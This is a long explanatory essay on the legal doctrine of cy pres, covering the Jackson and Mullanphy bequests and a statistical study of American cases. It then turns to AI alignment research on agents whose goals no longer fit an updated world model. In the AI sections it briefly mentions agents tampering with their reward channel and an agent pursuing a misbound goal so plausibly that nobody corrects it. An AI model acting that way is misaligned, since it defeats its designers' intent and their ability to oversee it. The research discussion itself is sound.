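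Their lawyers also argued that cy pres suited "a government of men, and not... a government of laws". They had some grounds for saying so, because the English Crown had claimed a power to redirect gifts for religions that the law did not tolerate. Money left for an assembly to read the Jewish law had once gone to a Christian chapel in a foundling hospital. Gray held that his court had no such power and could only carry out the donor's expressed intention as nearly as possible.

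### Jackson's gifts and the end of slavery

Francis Jackson, a Boston opponent of slavery, left $10,000 to a board that included the campaigners William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips. They were to spend it on books, newspapers, speeches and lectures that would "create a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery". He left the same board $2,000 for fugitive slaves, and gave another board $5,000 to help win the vote and other legal rights for women. Judges heard arguments in 1863 and 1865, but the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery before they decided the case.

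The women's rights gift failed at the first step because Gray held that a gift for changing the law was not a charity. He accepted the $10,000 antislavery gift as one for moral education, although the public sentiment Jackson wanted would hardly have ended slavery without a change in the law.

The heirs had a strong argument that abolition had left the trustees with nothing to do. They said that Jackson's aim was "not to educate, feed, clothe or transport slaves; but to free them", and the slaves were now free.

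Gray first pointed to how long Jackson had expected the work to last. Jackson had hoped that the anti-slavery board would become "a permanent organization", whereas the women's rights board was to continue only until women had equal rights. He evidently knew how to end a trust when its goal was reached, and he had not done so for the anti-slavery trust. This is Gray's best evidence because both clauses come from the same will.

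Gray then argued that neither of Jackson's purposes was complete. The immediate purpose was the moral education of the public, which would be useful for as long as people were selfish or cruel. The ultimate purpose was to better the condition of Black Americans, and the freed people badly needed schooling and help. Gray took the gift for fugitives as a sign that Jackson cared about the people themselves as well as about abolishing slavery.

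He also relied on two English charities for buying the freedom of slaves. In 1670 Lady Mico had left £1,000 to redeem "poor slaves". The fund had grown a hundredfold by the time Britain abolished slavery in its colonies, and the English court then used it for schools for the freed people there. In 1723 Thomas Betton had left half the income from his estate to redeem British slaves in Turkey or Barbary, and had forbidden any other use of it. When the trustees could find hardly any such slaves, the court gave the money to charity schools in England and Wales, partly because Betton had left another share of the income to charity schools in London.

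A court official thought Lady Mico was also thinking of captives on the Barbary coast. The Lord Chancellor nevertheless treated the two funds differently because Betton had named the places and she had not. On this approach, a donor who specifies less gives the court more discretion, whatever she intended.

Gray sent the choice of a substitute to a master, a court officer who hears the parties and proposes a plan. Four of the seven trustees wanted to spend part of what remained of the $10,000 on the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a weekly newspaper now campaigning for equal political rights for freed people. The master refused because the paper printed no more than three thousand copies and he thought it would do very little for the people Jackson had wanted to help. With the judges' approval, the trustees passed all the remaining money to the New England Branch of the American Freedmen's Union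 Commission, which ran schools across the South.

Of the $2,000, $1,049.90 was left. The trustees all recommended spending it on needy people of African descent in and around Boston. The judges agreed, and added a preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

The schools fit what Gray called Jackson's ultimate object, but they fit the immediate purpose less well. A campaigning newspaper does more than a school for freed people to educate public opinion, and Jackson had listed newspapers among the means. He had also told the trustees to act at their discretion, "without any responsibility to any one". Phillips, whom he had made their president, argued against the master's plan in person. The newspaper's demands for new laws may have counted against it, given the ruling on women's rights. But the judges never explained why bettering the condition of freed people should come before educating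 the public, though the choice between the two plans largely depended on that priority.

### The Mullanphy fund

In August 1849 Bryan Mullanphy, a former judge in St. Louis, wrote a will whose only gift was a third of his property, left to the city as a fund to relieve poor emigrants and travellers who came to St. Louis "on their way bona fide to settle in the West". That June the town had been full of people who had run out of money on the journey, and during a cholera epidemic one boat had landed 340 immigrants in a day. Mullanphy died in 1851, leaving the city about ninety pieces of real estate worth some $500,000.

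The Civil War interrupted the traffic, and new railways then gave travellers other routes. In 1916 the city asked a court for permission to sell the real estate and spend surplus income on other poor travellers. Mullanphy's relatives claimed the property, arguing that its purpose had failed. A trial judge sided with the city, but Williams (1920), in *City of St. Louis v. McAllister*, reversed the decision because nobody had shown that the purpose had failed even in part.

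The fund helped about 1,500 people a year from 1870 to 1896, including 1,791 in 1895. In 1896 the number fell to 387, and for most of the next two decades it was lower still, once only 68. But at about the time of the drop, the managers had stopped sending anyone to meet the trains and look for people in need. They put staff back in Union Station in July 1915, but by then the war in Europe had almost stopped immigration, and the staff's office was on the second floor, where poor travellers seldom went. Few people seemed to fit the description in Mullanphy's will, partly because hardly anyone had been looking for them.

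Williams also doubted that anyone had proved a surplus. The property brought in about $42,000 a year, but taxes were $10,000 and repairs were $15,000 to $20,000. The salaries listed in the evidence add up to roughly $10,400. That would leave between about $1,600 and $6,600 for the travellers, so there may have been very little to redirect.

After Congress restricted immigration, the relatives tried again. In *Thatcher v. Lewis* (1934), also reported as *Thatcher v. St. Louis*, they argued that Mullanphy had wanted to help only "settlers" and that there were no settlers any more. They said the West was settled once nearly all the public land had passed to private owners, and that a man going west to open a blacksmith's shop, mine for gold or practise law had never counted as a settler.

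The Missouri Supreme Court found this too narrow, since new communities also need blacksmiths and lawyers. The judges noted that the centre of the American population had moved further west at every census, and they were sure that poor families still came through St. Louis, now in Model T Fords. This shift is weak evidence of how many poor people passed through one city, but it was enough to answer an argument that there were none. The judges held that the people Mullanphy had described should come first.

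They then applied cy pres to the rest of the income and allowed the city to spend it on other poor immigrants and travellers. They thought Mullanphy had mainly been concerned with a problem in his own city, where poor travellers fell ill or ran out of money. They called the westward direction of travel "a matter of historical accident". They did not let the city spend the money on a building, because St. Louis already had offices and hospitals and they wanted the income to go to relief.

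From 1920, the year Williams ruled, the managers helped anyone in need, whichever way the person was travelling. They did so without permission until the judges approved the practice fourteen years later.

### How broadly to state the purpose

The result in the Mullanphy case depended on how the judges described his aim. Each broader description admits more people.

| Description of the aim | Family claiming public land in the West | Poor blacksmith moving to Denver | Poor woman stranded on her way to New York | Poor family living in St. Louis |
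|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help people take up public land (the relatives) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Help poor travellers on their way to settle in the West (the will) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Relieve poor travellers stranded in St. Louis (the 1934 judges) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relieve poverty in St. Louis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nobody proposed the last description, but the judges' reasons do not clearly exclude it. They said that a donor has a general charitable intent if he gives money for a continuing problem, such as poverty, sickness or distress, and a poor family that has always lived in St. Louis has those problems too.

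At another point the judges said the gift was mainly meant to benefit the city and its people, and that mercy to the travellers was a secondary motive. If benefiting the city were the only aim, the managers could use the money to buy every penniless newcomer a ticout of town. Mullanphy made the city his trustee, but he told it to relieve the travellers.

Mullanphy's one sentence gives the judges some support. In 1849 almost every honest traveller who reached St. Louis was heading west, so he may have been describing the people he saw in the streets. The judges thought "bona fide" was meant to keep out the gamblers and thieves who followed the crowds. They also noted that he had not asked for the money to return to his relatives, who received the other two-thirds of his property. This last point is as weak as it was in Kimbrough's case, since Mullanphy may never have expected the gift to fail.

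The wording also supports the opposite reading. Mullanphy could have included all poor travellers coming to St. Louis, but he required a genuine intention to settle. He was writing at the height of the Gold Rush, when many of the men passing through meant to dig for gold and go home. His words would exclude them, which suggests that he may have cared what people did after they left St. Louis. The will therefore gives much stronger support for putting settlers first than for treating their destination as incidental.

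A sensible practice is to broaden the donor's description only as far as is needed to put the money to use. If a court takes a gift for poor travellers passing through St. Louis on their way West and applies it to relieving poverty in the city, it drops both the requirement that recipients be travelling and the requirement that they be going West. Nothing in 1934 made it necessary to drop both.

Some judges have refused to broaden the purpose. Gray described an English will that left money to continue *The Voice of Humanity*, a periodical published by an association for protecting animals. No issue had appeared for nearly a year before the testator signed the will. The judge held that the testator had wanted to support the periodical itself rather than its principles, so the gift failed.

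Other courts have broadened the purpose but given the original beneficiaries priority. Queen Elizabeth founded a hospital for forty lepers, but it had only three members left by the time leprosy had almost disappeared from England. Lord Eldon gave its income to a general infirmary, with preference for any lepers who came. The fugitives in Boston and the settlers in St. Louis received similar preferences. A preference takes little from the new beneficiaries if few of the old class remain, and nobody has to go back to court if more appear.

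### What a study of American decisions found

Ryan and his research assistants searched a legal database for American cases about cy pres and found 1,561. They could code just over 1,300 of them, dating from 1820 to 2019. For each case, they recorded the kind of trust and whether the court had used cy pres to change it. Ryan then ran a logistic regression on 1,234 cases. This method estimates how each feature of a trust affects the odds of an outcome while holding the other features constant.

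He reports the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the odds that a court will use cy pres double, which is different from doubling the probability. The right-hand column below converts each ratio into a probability for a case that would otherwise have an even chance.

| Feature of the trust | Odds ratio | Probability, if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Money goes back to the donor's side or to someone else if the purpose fails | 0.174 | 15% |
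| Private people or a business benefit first | 0.469 | 32% |
| General public purpose | 1.363 | 58% |
| Educational purpose | 1.755 | 64% |
| Medical purpose | 2.004 | 67% |

Religious trusts, cemeteries, trusts with racial restrictions, and trusts for art, libraries and museums showed no statistically significant effect.

The odds also rose over time. Ryan reports an increase of 1.4 per cent a decade, but the constant in his model makes sense only if he entered decades as calendar years, such as 1950. In that case, the increase is about 1.4 per cent a year, or 15 per cent a decade. Some of the increase must reflect the doctrine's slow acceptance, since many early American courts rejected cy pres altogether. The number of cases peaked between about 1940 and 1970 and has fallen since.

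The strongest result is easy to explain, because a donor who names someone else to take the money has already said what should happen if the purpose fails, and courts seem mostly to respect that. The preference for schools and hospitals is harder to interpret. Ryan suggests that judges may favour these trusts because they think they do the most good, or that better lawyers may have drafted them. The first explanation would give critics of cy pres good reason to be suspicious, but the data cannot separate the two.

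The study is also limited to disputes that produced an opinion in the database, so it leaves out families and trustees who settled quietly. In some of the cases without cy pres, the court upheld the trust exactly as it stood, so a low figure does not mean that charities lost. Ryan also did not measure how close each substitute was to the original purpose, which would matter most to the donor.

### Whether judges find the intent or supply it

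Eighty-five years after Mullanphy wrote his one sentence, the judges found a primary and a secondary motive in it. They probably did not learn all this from the will. Johnson makes a related criticism of how courts classify trust terms. Courts can change an administrative term fairly freely under a doctrine called deviation, but they need cy pres to change a term that is part of the purpose. Johnson thinks the line between the two kinds of term is largely illusory, so a court can decide the outcome in advance by choosing a label.

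Farrer's fund shows how much such a label can matter. The Attorney General argued that its purpose was simply to reduce the national debt, so the long wait was a question of timing and the original purpose was still possible. Zacaroli held that the waiting was part of the purpose, and that the purpose had therefore failed.

Johnson wants courts to use cy pres more widely, because the narrow approach leaves charitable money tied to archaic and unproductive uses. In *Reforming Cy Pres Reform*, Atkinson (1993) objects that such reforms only move power between dead donors and the state. He would instead leave the decision to the trustees. He argues that enforcing the donor's control matters less than reformers assume, and that charitable efficiency is an inadequate standard for judges. He returned to the subject in *The Low Road to Cy Pres Reform* (2007), whose subtitle calls for removing "dead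 hand control" of charitable assets.

Jackson's will supports Atkinson's argument well. Jackson had picked his trustees, and several had worked with him against slavery, so they were better placed than a court officer to say whether he would have wanted to support the newspaper. The Mullanphy fund offers much weaker support. A committee reported in 1874 that the fund's managers had kept no minutes during its first thirteen years and had let much of the property fall into disrepair. Later managers stopped looking for the people they were supposed to help. Trustees who knew the donor know things about him that a judge doesn't, but their successors may lack that knowledge and have little interest in his wishes.

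Parliament has moved slightly towards Atkinson's position. If a charity asks the public for money for a particular project and the project fails, the *Charities Act 2011* now lets its trustees choose a similar purpose by majority vote. They need the Charity Commission's consent if more than £1,000 is involved.

Defenders of cy pres can reply that returning the money also requires a guess. A judge who gives a failed fund to the heirs has to assume that the donor would have preferred them to any similar charity, and after a century the heirs may be people the donor never met. Under Section 413, courts apply a set presumption when the donor has left no evidence of what he wanted, so they have less need to pretend to know. Donors can specify a different outcome, though many will not know the rule.

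Some critics think the code leans too far towards the public interest and want courts to presume a specific intent instead. Under that presumption, Mullanphy's relatives would have had a good chance of taking the fund once poor settlers stopped passing through St. Louis, because his single sentence contains little evidence of a broader intent. Jackson's trustees might still have won, since he had asked for a permanent organisation.

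## How an artificial agent could carry a goal into a new model of the world

The judges who widened Mullanphy's gift could consider why he had made it. An artificial agent may have only a rule that scores the situations its model can represent. If it adopts a better model, the rule may no longer apply to anything. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in examples much simpler than a will, some small enough to work through by hand.

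An agent's ontology is the set of objects and states in which its model describes the world. Its goal often takes the form of a utility function, which gives each state a number, and the agent chooses the actions it expects to lead to the highest numbers. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a set temperature. Its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. Atoms are not basic objects in quantum physics, so if the agent adopts a quantum model, it may find no atoms there. It is then in an ontological crisis, because it has the same goal but cannot use its new, more accurate model to tell how well it is doing.

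People can have such crises too. The entry *ontological crisis* on the web forum LessWrong gives the example of a religious believer who loses faith and has to rebuild preferences that depended on God. According to the blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018), discussions of AI usually pick crises whose solution is fairly obvious to a human reader. The temperature example is open to this criticism, since quantum physics has its own definition of temperature and the programmers would surely want the agent to use it.

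Programmers can avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for instance, tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel, and those numbers stay the same whatever the agent thinks is causing them. De Blanc rejected this solution because a reward is only a proxy for the changes we want in the world, and an agent might tamper with it. Hibbard (2012) had a similar worry and, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed giving the agent specifications to match to whatever model it learns. The specification of a person could include a name, an address, a physical description and photographs, much as a will gives the name and address of a charity. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

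### De Blanc's map from new states to old ones

De Blanc's method translates the utility function automatically. Call the old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁. The method finds a map, φ, that takes each state in O₁ to a probability distribution over the states in O₀. Suppose φ matches a new state to old state *a* with probability 0.7 and to old state *b* with probability 0.3. If the agent valued *a* at 10 and *b* at 0, it should value the new state at 7. In general, for a new state n,

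U₁(n) = Σ φ(o | n) × U₀(o),

where the sum runs over all the old states o. Mathematicians write this as U₀∘φ, the old utility function composed with φ.

To find φ, de Blanc assumes that both ontologies are finite state models. At each step the agent acts, the world enters one of a fixed number of hidden states, and the agent receives a signal. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each signal in each state. Both models have the same actions and signals.

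Both models describe the same reality, so de Blanc looks for the closest thing to an exact equivalence between them. He adds a map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹, which need not be a true inverse despite the notation. With both maps, each model can simulate the other. The agent can translate a new state into the old model, use that model to predict what an action would do, and translate the outcome back. This should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also predict similar signals.

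He measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q). It is zero when the distribution Q equals P, and it grows when Q gives little probability to things that P makes likely. The method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise this total:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The two sums compare predictions about what each action does, and the terms with A compare predictions about signals. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each signal term, which makes the matrices the wrong size, but his text describes the comparison shown here.) The total doesn't include the agent's utility function, so φ doesn't depend on it.

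### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

He searched for the best maps by hill climbing, in which a program makes small changes and keeps those that improve the total. The program got stuck at several different solutions, so he ran it ten times from random starting points and took the best result. The table shows the effect of that result on two possible goals.

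| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the old second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The ends are easy to match because the agent can see them. If φ matched the new right end to the old third square, for example, it would predict the wrong signal. The three squares in between look alike, so the method has to tell them apart by where the agent's moves from each one lead.

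The match is poor in the middle. If the agent starts on the new third square and moves right, it will certainly reach the fourth, but calculating the move through the old model gives the fourth square a probability of only 0.36, the right end 0.50 and the third square 0.14. De Blanc observes that translating into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This holds for the ends, but the new third square comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276.

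The goal de Blanc considered, standing at the right end, carries over intact. A goal of standing on the old second square is less straightforward, because that square was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right. In the longer corridor, those descriptions fit different squares, the second and the third. The translated goal assigns a value of 1 to the second square and about 0.5 to the third, so the agent goes to the second.

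That suits a designer who chose the old square because it was next to a door at the left end. If she wanted the agent two steps from a window at the right end, it will stand in the wrong place and give itself the highest score. De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so it can't take her reason into account. The figure of 0.503 measures how well the squares fit, not how likely she was to have meant the third square. Field's partial denotation, by contrast, had no weights.

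### Limits and objections

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said he hoped only to open the subject. The method works only for finite state models and takes too much computation for large ones. He left unresolved what to do if someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if a model is continuous. He also wondered whether the agent should have two ontologies at all. Its designers could instead give it one model with utilities for only some of the states and let it generalise to the rest.

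One objection is that the evidence for a new model usually shows how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with a rule for combining velocities. An agent that compared only the structure of its models would ignore this information. Boston's managers had watched aldermen succeed selectmen, so they did not have to infer it from the workings of city government.

Another objection is that the translated goal can be too crude. Suppose an agent lives on a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and values each position at its own number. It then discovers that the line has a hundred positions, ten for each of the old ones. If φ matches each new position to the old one that contains it, positions 50 to 59 all score 5, and an agent at 50 has no reason to move to 59, though it was presumably meant to keep moving up the line. A smoother rule could assign values that rise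 from 4.55 at position 50 to 5.45 at position 59, which keeps the average at 5.

De Blanc's φ can do some smoothing because it uses probabilities, as it did for the third square of the corridor. But the old goal does not determine whether the new one should be smooth. Steps are good enough for an agent that only has to be in the right postal district. The designers would have to add a preference about how to extend preferences, and a dead principal may have left no sign of one.

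### The diamond maximizer

The diamond maximizer is a thought experiment about an agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks easy to define because it doesn't involve concepts like justice or happiness. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms.

AIXI could not pursue even this goal. It considers every computer program that might predict its camera's signals, and a program that predicts them well may represent the world in any way, so there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. Suppose, then, that the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, and they let the agent consider only universes whose basic parts are atoms. In its models carbon is object type 6, and its utility function counts type-6 objects bound to four others of the same type.

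The agent then runs into results that only nuclear and quantum physics can explain. It cannot adopt those theories, because none of the universes it can consider contains nuclei. The simplest explanation left is a universe of indivisible atoms, in which an enormous computer simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. So the agent tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside the computer and ignores the diamonds in front of it, which it takes to be part of the simulation.

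De Blanc's agent accepts the new model and then has to translate its goal, whereas the diamond maximizer forces the new evidence into its old ontology. The maximizer's utility function still works perfectly, but almost nothing the maximizer does with it helps the people who wrote the function.

A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would count those. Attaching an old goal to the objects in a new model of the world is called rebinding. An agent would probably need to do this long before anyone discovered new physics, because a practical agent would not model every atom. It would think about wings when working out how an aeroplane flies and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it might have to identify the diamonds again whenever it found a more efficient way to represent them.

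The programmers could give the agent a description to look for in each new model, such as a thing with six parts of one kind that is bound to four similar things. Or they could show it pictures of diamonds and tell it to look for what caused the pictures. These methods correspond roughly to the description and causal theories of reference, and they have similar weaknesses. A description fails if the programmers are wrong about how carbon is built. A picture of a diamond has many causes, including the camera, the lamp and the jeweller who put the stone on the table.

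### Carbon-14 and the choice of a new definition

Most carbon atoms have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same bonds and could make a diamond, but it is heavier and radioactive. Half of any quantity turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Programmers who knew nothing about neutrons would have used "carbon" for both kinds without noticing. Once the agent knows the difference, it has to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

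Further study of carbon-14 will not settle whether diamond made from it counts. It probably does if the programmers wanted something hard that sparkles, but not if they wanted something that would last a million years. Rebinding is therefore partly a value judgment, even though the facts about protons and neutrons are not in dispute. An agent that simply replaces "carbon" with "nuclei with six protons" also makes that judgment, possibly without noticing.

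People face the same problem with chimpanzees. We are used to caring about whole human minds. Once we describe a mind as a collection of abilities, we have to decide how much to care about an animal that can plan but has no language with complex grammar. Two people could agree on every fact about chimpanzee brains and still disagree about how much to care.

An agent that is unsure could ask its programmers, but it would first have to identify them in its new model. If its instructions describe a programmer as a creature made of basic carbon atoms, then once it learns that carbon atoms are not basic, nothing fits its description of a programmer or of a diamond. Defining the programmers as the cause of the agent's own code might work better, since that does not depend on what they are made of, though the agent would need a model in which it could trace causes. The agent also has to notice that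 it needs to ask. If its definition is slightly wrong, it may carry on confidently, and its behaviour may look so nearly right that nobody corrects it.

A dead principal cannot answer questions, and an agent that consulted a stored version of the principal would first have to decide whether that version was the right person to ask.

### Concept extrapolation

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues start from the idea that most human concepts stand for collections of features that usually occur together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Matija Franklin, Rebecca Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, illustrates this with death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always went with it. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and start it again. A police robot using the old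 definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons, and an executor using it might begin selling a patient's house during her surgery.

In the paper's terms, model splintering happens when conditions change so much that an old definition no longer works, because the features it relied on no longer occur together. The remedy is concept extrapolation, which means extending the concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. For example, doctors now generally judge death by the state of the brain, but a treatment that could rebuild brains would force them to reconsider. The paper says that parliaments already spend much of their time clarifying concepts when new situations arise.

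An agent that tries to preserve as much of a goal's meaning as possible must still decide which part of the meaning matters most. "Honour" once combined integrity, reputation, high birth and chastity. If a man told his descendants to guard the family's honour, they could preserve much of that meaning by protecting the family's reputation, or by telling the truth even if the family lost its reputation as a result.

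Detecting a splinter is easier than repairing it. An agent might be trained to count cubes in a factory that handles red cubes, which are smooth and dark, and blue eggs, which are furry and glow. It would give the same answers in training whether it counted red things, smooth things, dark things or cubes, or averaged the four counts. But a new red cube that is dark and furry would score 1 if the agent counts red things, 0 if it counts smooth things, and 0.75 if it averages all four features. This disagreement is a sign that the agent should be more cautious or ask for help.

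The test is like trying each meaning of "mass" in an old sentence, except that the agent has to list the meanings itself. A new feature does not always cause trouble. If some of the cubes turn out to be reddish purple but are still smooth and dark, the agent can treat reddish purple as red and all the counts will agree.

### The coin experiment

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding lava and monsters. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so an agent that pursued the coin and one that just went right would earn the same reward. The team then put the coin in random places and tested each agent on 50,000 new levels.

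The standard agent had trained on 100,000 levels. It usually went right, and in one level it jumped endlessly against the far wall with the coin behind it. The team compared it with a baseline agent that chose only among moves to the right.

The team's own agent used the ACE algorithm. After the same kind of training, it explored 50 of the new levels and collected images without receiving any reward. From these images and its training data it produced two hypotheses about its goal, one matching "go right" and the other "get the coin". A person looked at a picture illustrating each and chose the coin. The agent then trained on the new levels for another 100,000 steps, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. A "prudent" version had no human help and tried to maximise the average of the two hypotheses.

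| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The human choice supplied a single bit of information and added about six percentage points, but it came from a living person who knew the right answer. When the principal is dead, only the prudent version is available. That version did well partly because the game lets an agent collect a coin and then carry on to the right, whereas an executor who has to pay a whole legacy to one of two churches can't satisfy both interpretations.

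Training on more varied examples is a simpler way to solve this particular problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. So the ACE result matters most when nobody can provide more varied examples in advance, as is usually the case for someone writing a will. ACE is proprietary, and the ACE paper does not explain how it arrives at its hypotheses. An executor would most like to copy that step, because they can't choose the right reading of an instruction unless they think of it.

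### Natural latents

De Blanc and Armstrong both begin with an agent whose goal no longer fits its model of the world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, instead ask which concepts are guaranteed to carry over into another model. They study latent variables, such as the bias of a coin, which a model uses to explain what an agent observes but which the agent does not observe directly. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* connects this to goals by pointing out that people care about latent variables in their own models of the world, not about the exact state of the universe. For example, a man who wants to help apprentices does not have a preference about the position of each of their atoms.

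Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know Λ, looking at one part tells you nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either part is enough on its own to work out Λ.

Suppose a parish register and a tax roll both record a family's surname, each on a page whose number is unrelated to the surname or to the other page number. You can read the surname in either document, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about the tax roll from the register. The surname is therefore a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. You can estimate it precisely from any fairly large portion of the gas, and once you know it, you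 can learn almost nothing about the details of one portion from the details of another some distance away.

Their main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation, but they may have completely different ideas about what is behind the observations. Alice wants a guarantee that someone who knows the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers, whichever latent he uses. They prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

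If her latent is natural, both parts of the world contain it. Bob's latent must contain anything the parts share, because otherwise they would still be related once he knew the latent's value. So his latent must contain hers.

The other half of the proof relies on Bob's freedom to choose his latent. He could use all of X₁, which trivially satisfies mediation, and Alice's latent would then have to be something he could work out from X₁ alone. He could equally choose X₂. Her latent must therefore be readable from either part, which is the redundancy condition. In the example of the documents, if Alice's latent is the surname together with the page number in the register, it satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because Bob might be using the tax roll, which does not give that page number.

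The guarantee weakens gradually if the conditions hold only approximately. In one of the paper's examples, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails was more common, then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. Someone who has seen one batch of tosses would have, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other (a single fair toss has one bit). The theorem implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

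Many ordinary concepts may not qualify. Two brothers' heights are related, but you can't determine exactly what family influence they share from either height alone, so there is no exact natural latent of this kind between them. Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem shows only that it can be translated, not which word in Bob's language expresses it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work that out.

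The requirement that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is also strict. An earlier post, *natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures*, gives a counterexample in which two agents' predictions are very close by the usual measure but their natural latents do not match. A later post, *a robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, partly solves this problem. It shows that if an agent combines several models, and a latent stays natural however the agent changes the weights on them, then the latent is approximately natural in each model. The post's example is "market conditions" in a set of models of share prices. If one of the models just generated random prices, the latent would fail this test.

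Wentworth and Lorell also hoped to cover a looser kind of natural latent, one that the two parts of the world do not completely determine. They announced a proof that whenever a looser latent exists, a strict one does too, but withdrew it in an update to the online version of *Natural Latents* because of a "fatal flaw", and said the problem was still open. The theorem about Alice and Bob does not depend on that proof, but may apply to fewer real concepts than they had expected.

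Some researchers think different minds often arrive at the same concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings before hearing the words. Researchers also find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and can sometimes merge separately trained networks. Critics reply that today's AI systems all learn from human photographs, text and code, so they would tend to share our concepts even if other ways of dividing up the world worked just as well. That doubt matters less for wills, because the principal and the delegate have usually lived in much the same world, though perhaps a century apart.

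### A corrected model and a changed world

In the corridor and diamond examples, the agent's model was wrong and the world stayed the same. De Blanc's corridor always had five squares, and diamonds contained nuclei before anyone knew it. Franklin was right that Boston had selectmen in 1789, but the office disappeared in 1822, and studying the selectmen more closely could not have told anyone that aldermen would replace them.

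This limits what a method like de Blanc's can do for a will. His φ matches two descriptions of the same state of the world, but the Boston of 1789 and the Boston of 1836 are different states. A good model would include both and show that the selectmen had gone. A delegate with this model would know what Franklin meant by "selectmen" and that the word no longer applied to anyone, but he would still not know Franklin's second choice. A complete utility function would supply it. Such a function gives a value to every possible state, including those without selectmen, whereas a will covers only the few situations its writer thought of.

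The theorem about natural latents has a similar limit. Franklin expected Boston to have plenty of young men who had served apprenticeships, but a manager in 1880 knew it had very few, so their predictions about the city in 1880 differed. They might have agreed about the Boston of 1789, and if they did, and "apprentice" stood for a natural latent, the manager could in principle have recovered Franklin's concept exactly. He would then have known who used to qualify for a loan, but would still have had to decide whom to lend to in 1880.

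English courts make a similar distinction in cases on closed institutions. They can correct a name that was already out of date when the testator signed the will, as with Queen's College, Belfast. But if the institution closed after the signing, there is no mistake to correct, and the courts may need to apply cy pres.

Concept extrapolation is closer to the problem of old wills, because it deals with changes in the world as well as mistakes about it. Surgery, for example, changed what could happen after a heart stopped. But death was a fairly lucky case, since the loss of brain function had always been one of its features, and doctors could keep relying on that feature when the others no longer occurred together. Franklin's managers could similarly have kept the requirements that a borrower be young and want to set up in business, and dropped the apprenticeship. The methods for artificial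 agents could have helped them see that these features no longer went together, but not which of them Franklin would have given up first.

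## Consulting a stored or simulated version of the dead person

Only Franklin could have said which of his conditions for borrowers he would have given up first. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, considers how an institution might keep someone like him available to ask. It argues that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. An executor needs far less time, but the essay's method for interpreting old goals would also suit a will.

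### A judge that starts afresh each time

Written instructions preserve only a little of what their writer thought. The Bible, to take the essay's example, does not record enough of its writers' views for anyone to work out what they would have said about dilemmas that new technology creates. A stored mind could preserve much more. It might be a whole-brain emulation (a working digital copy of a particular person's brain, which nobody can make yet) or an AI system that had discussed borderline cases with the principal at length and held a large amount of information about him.

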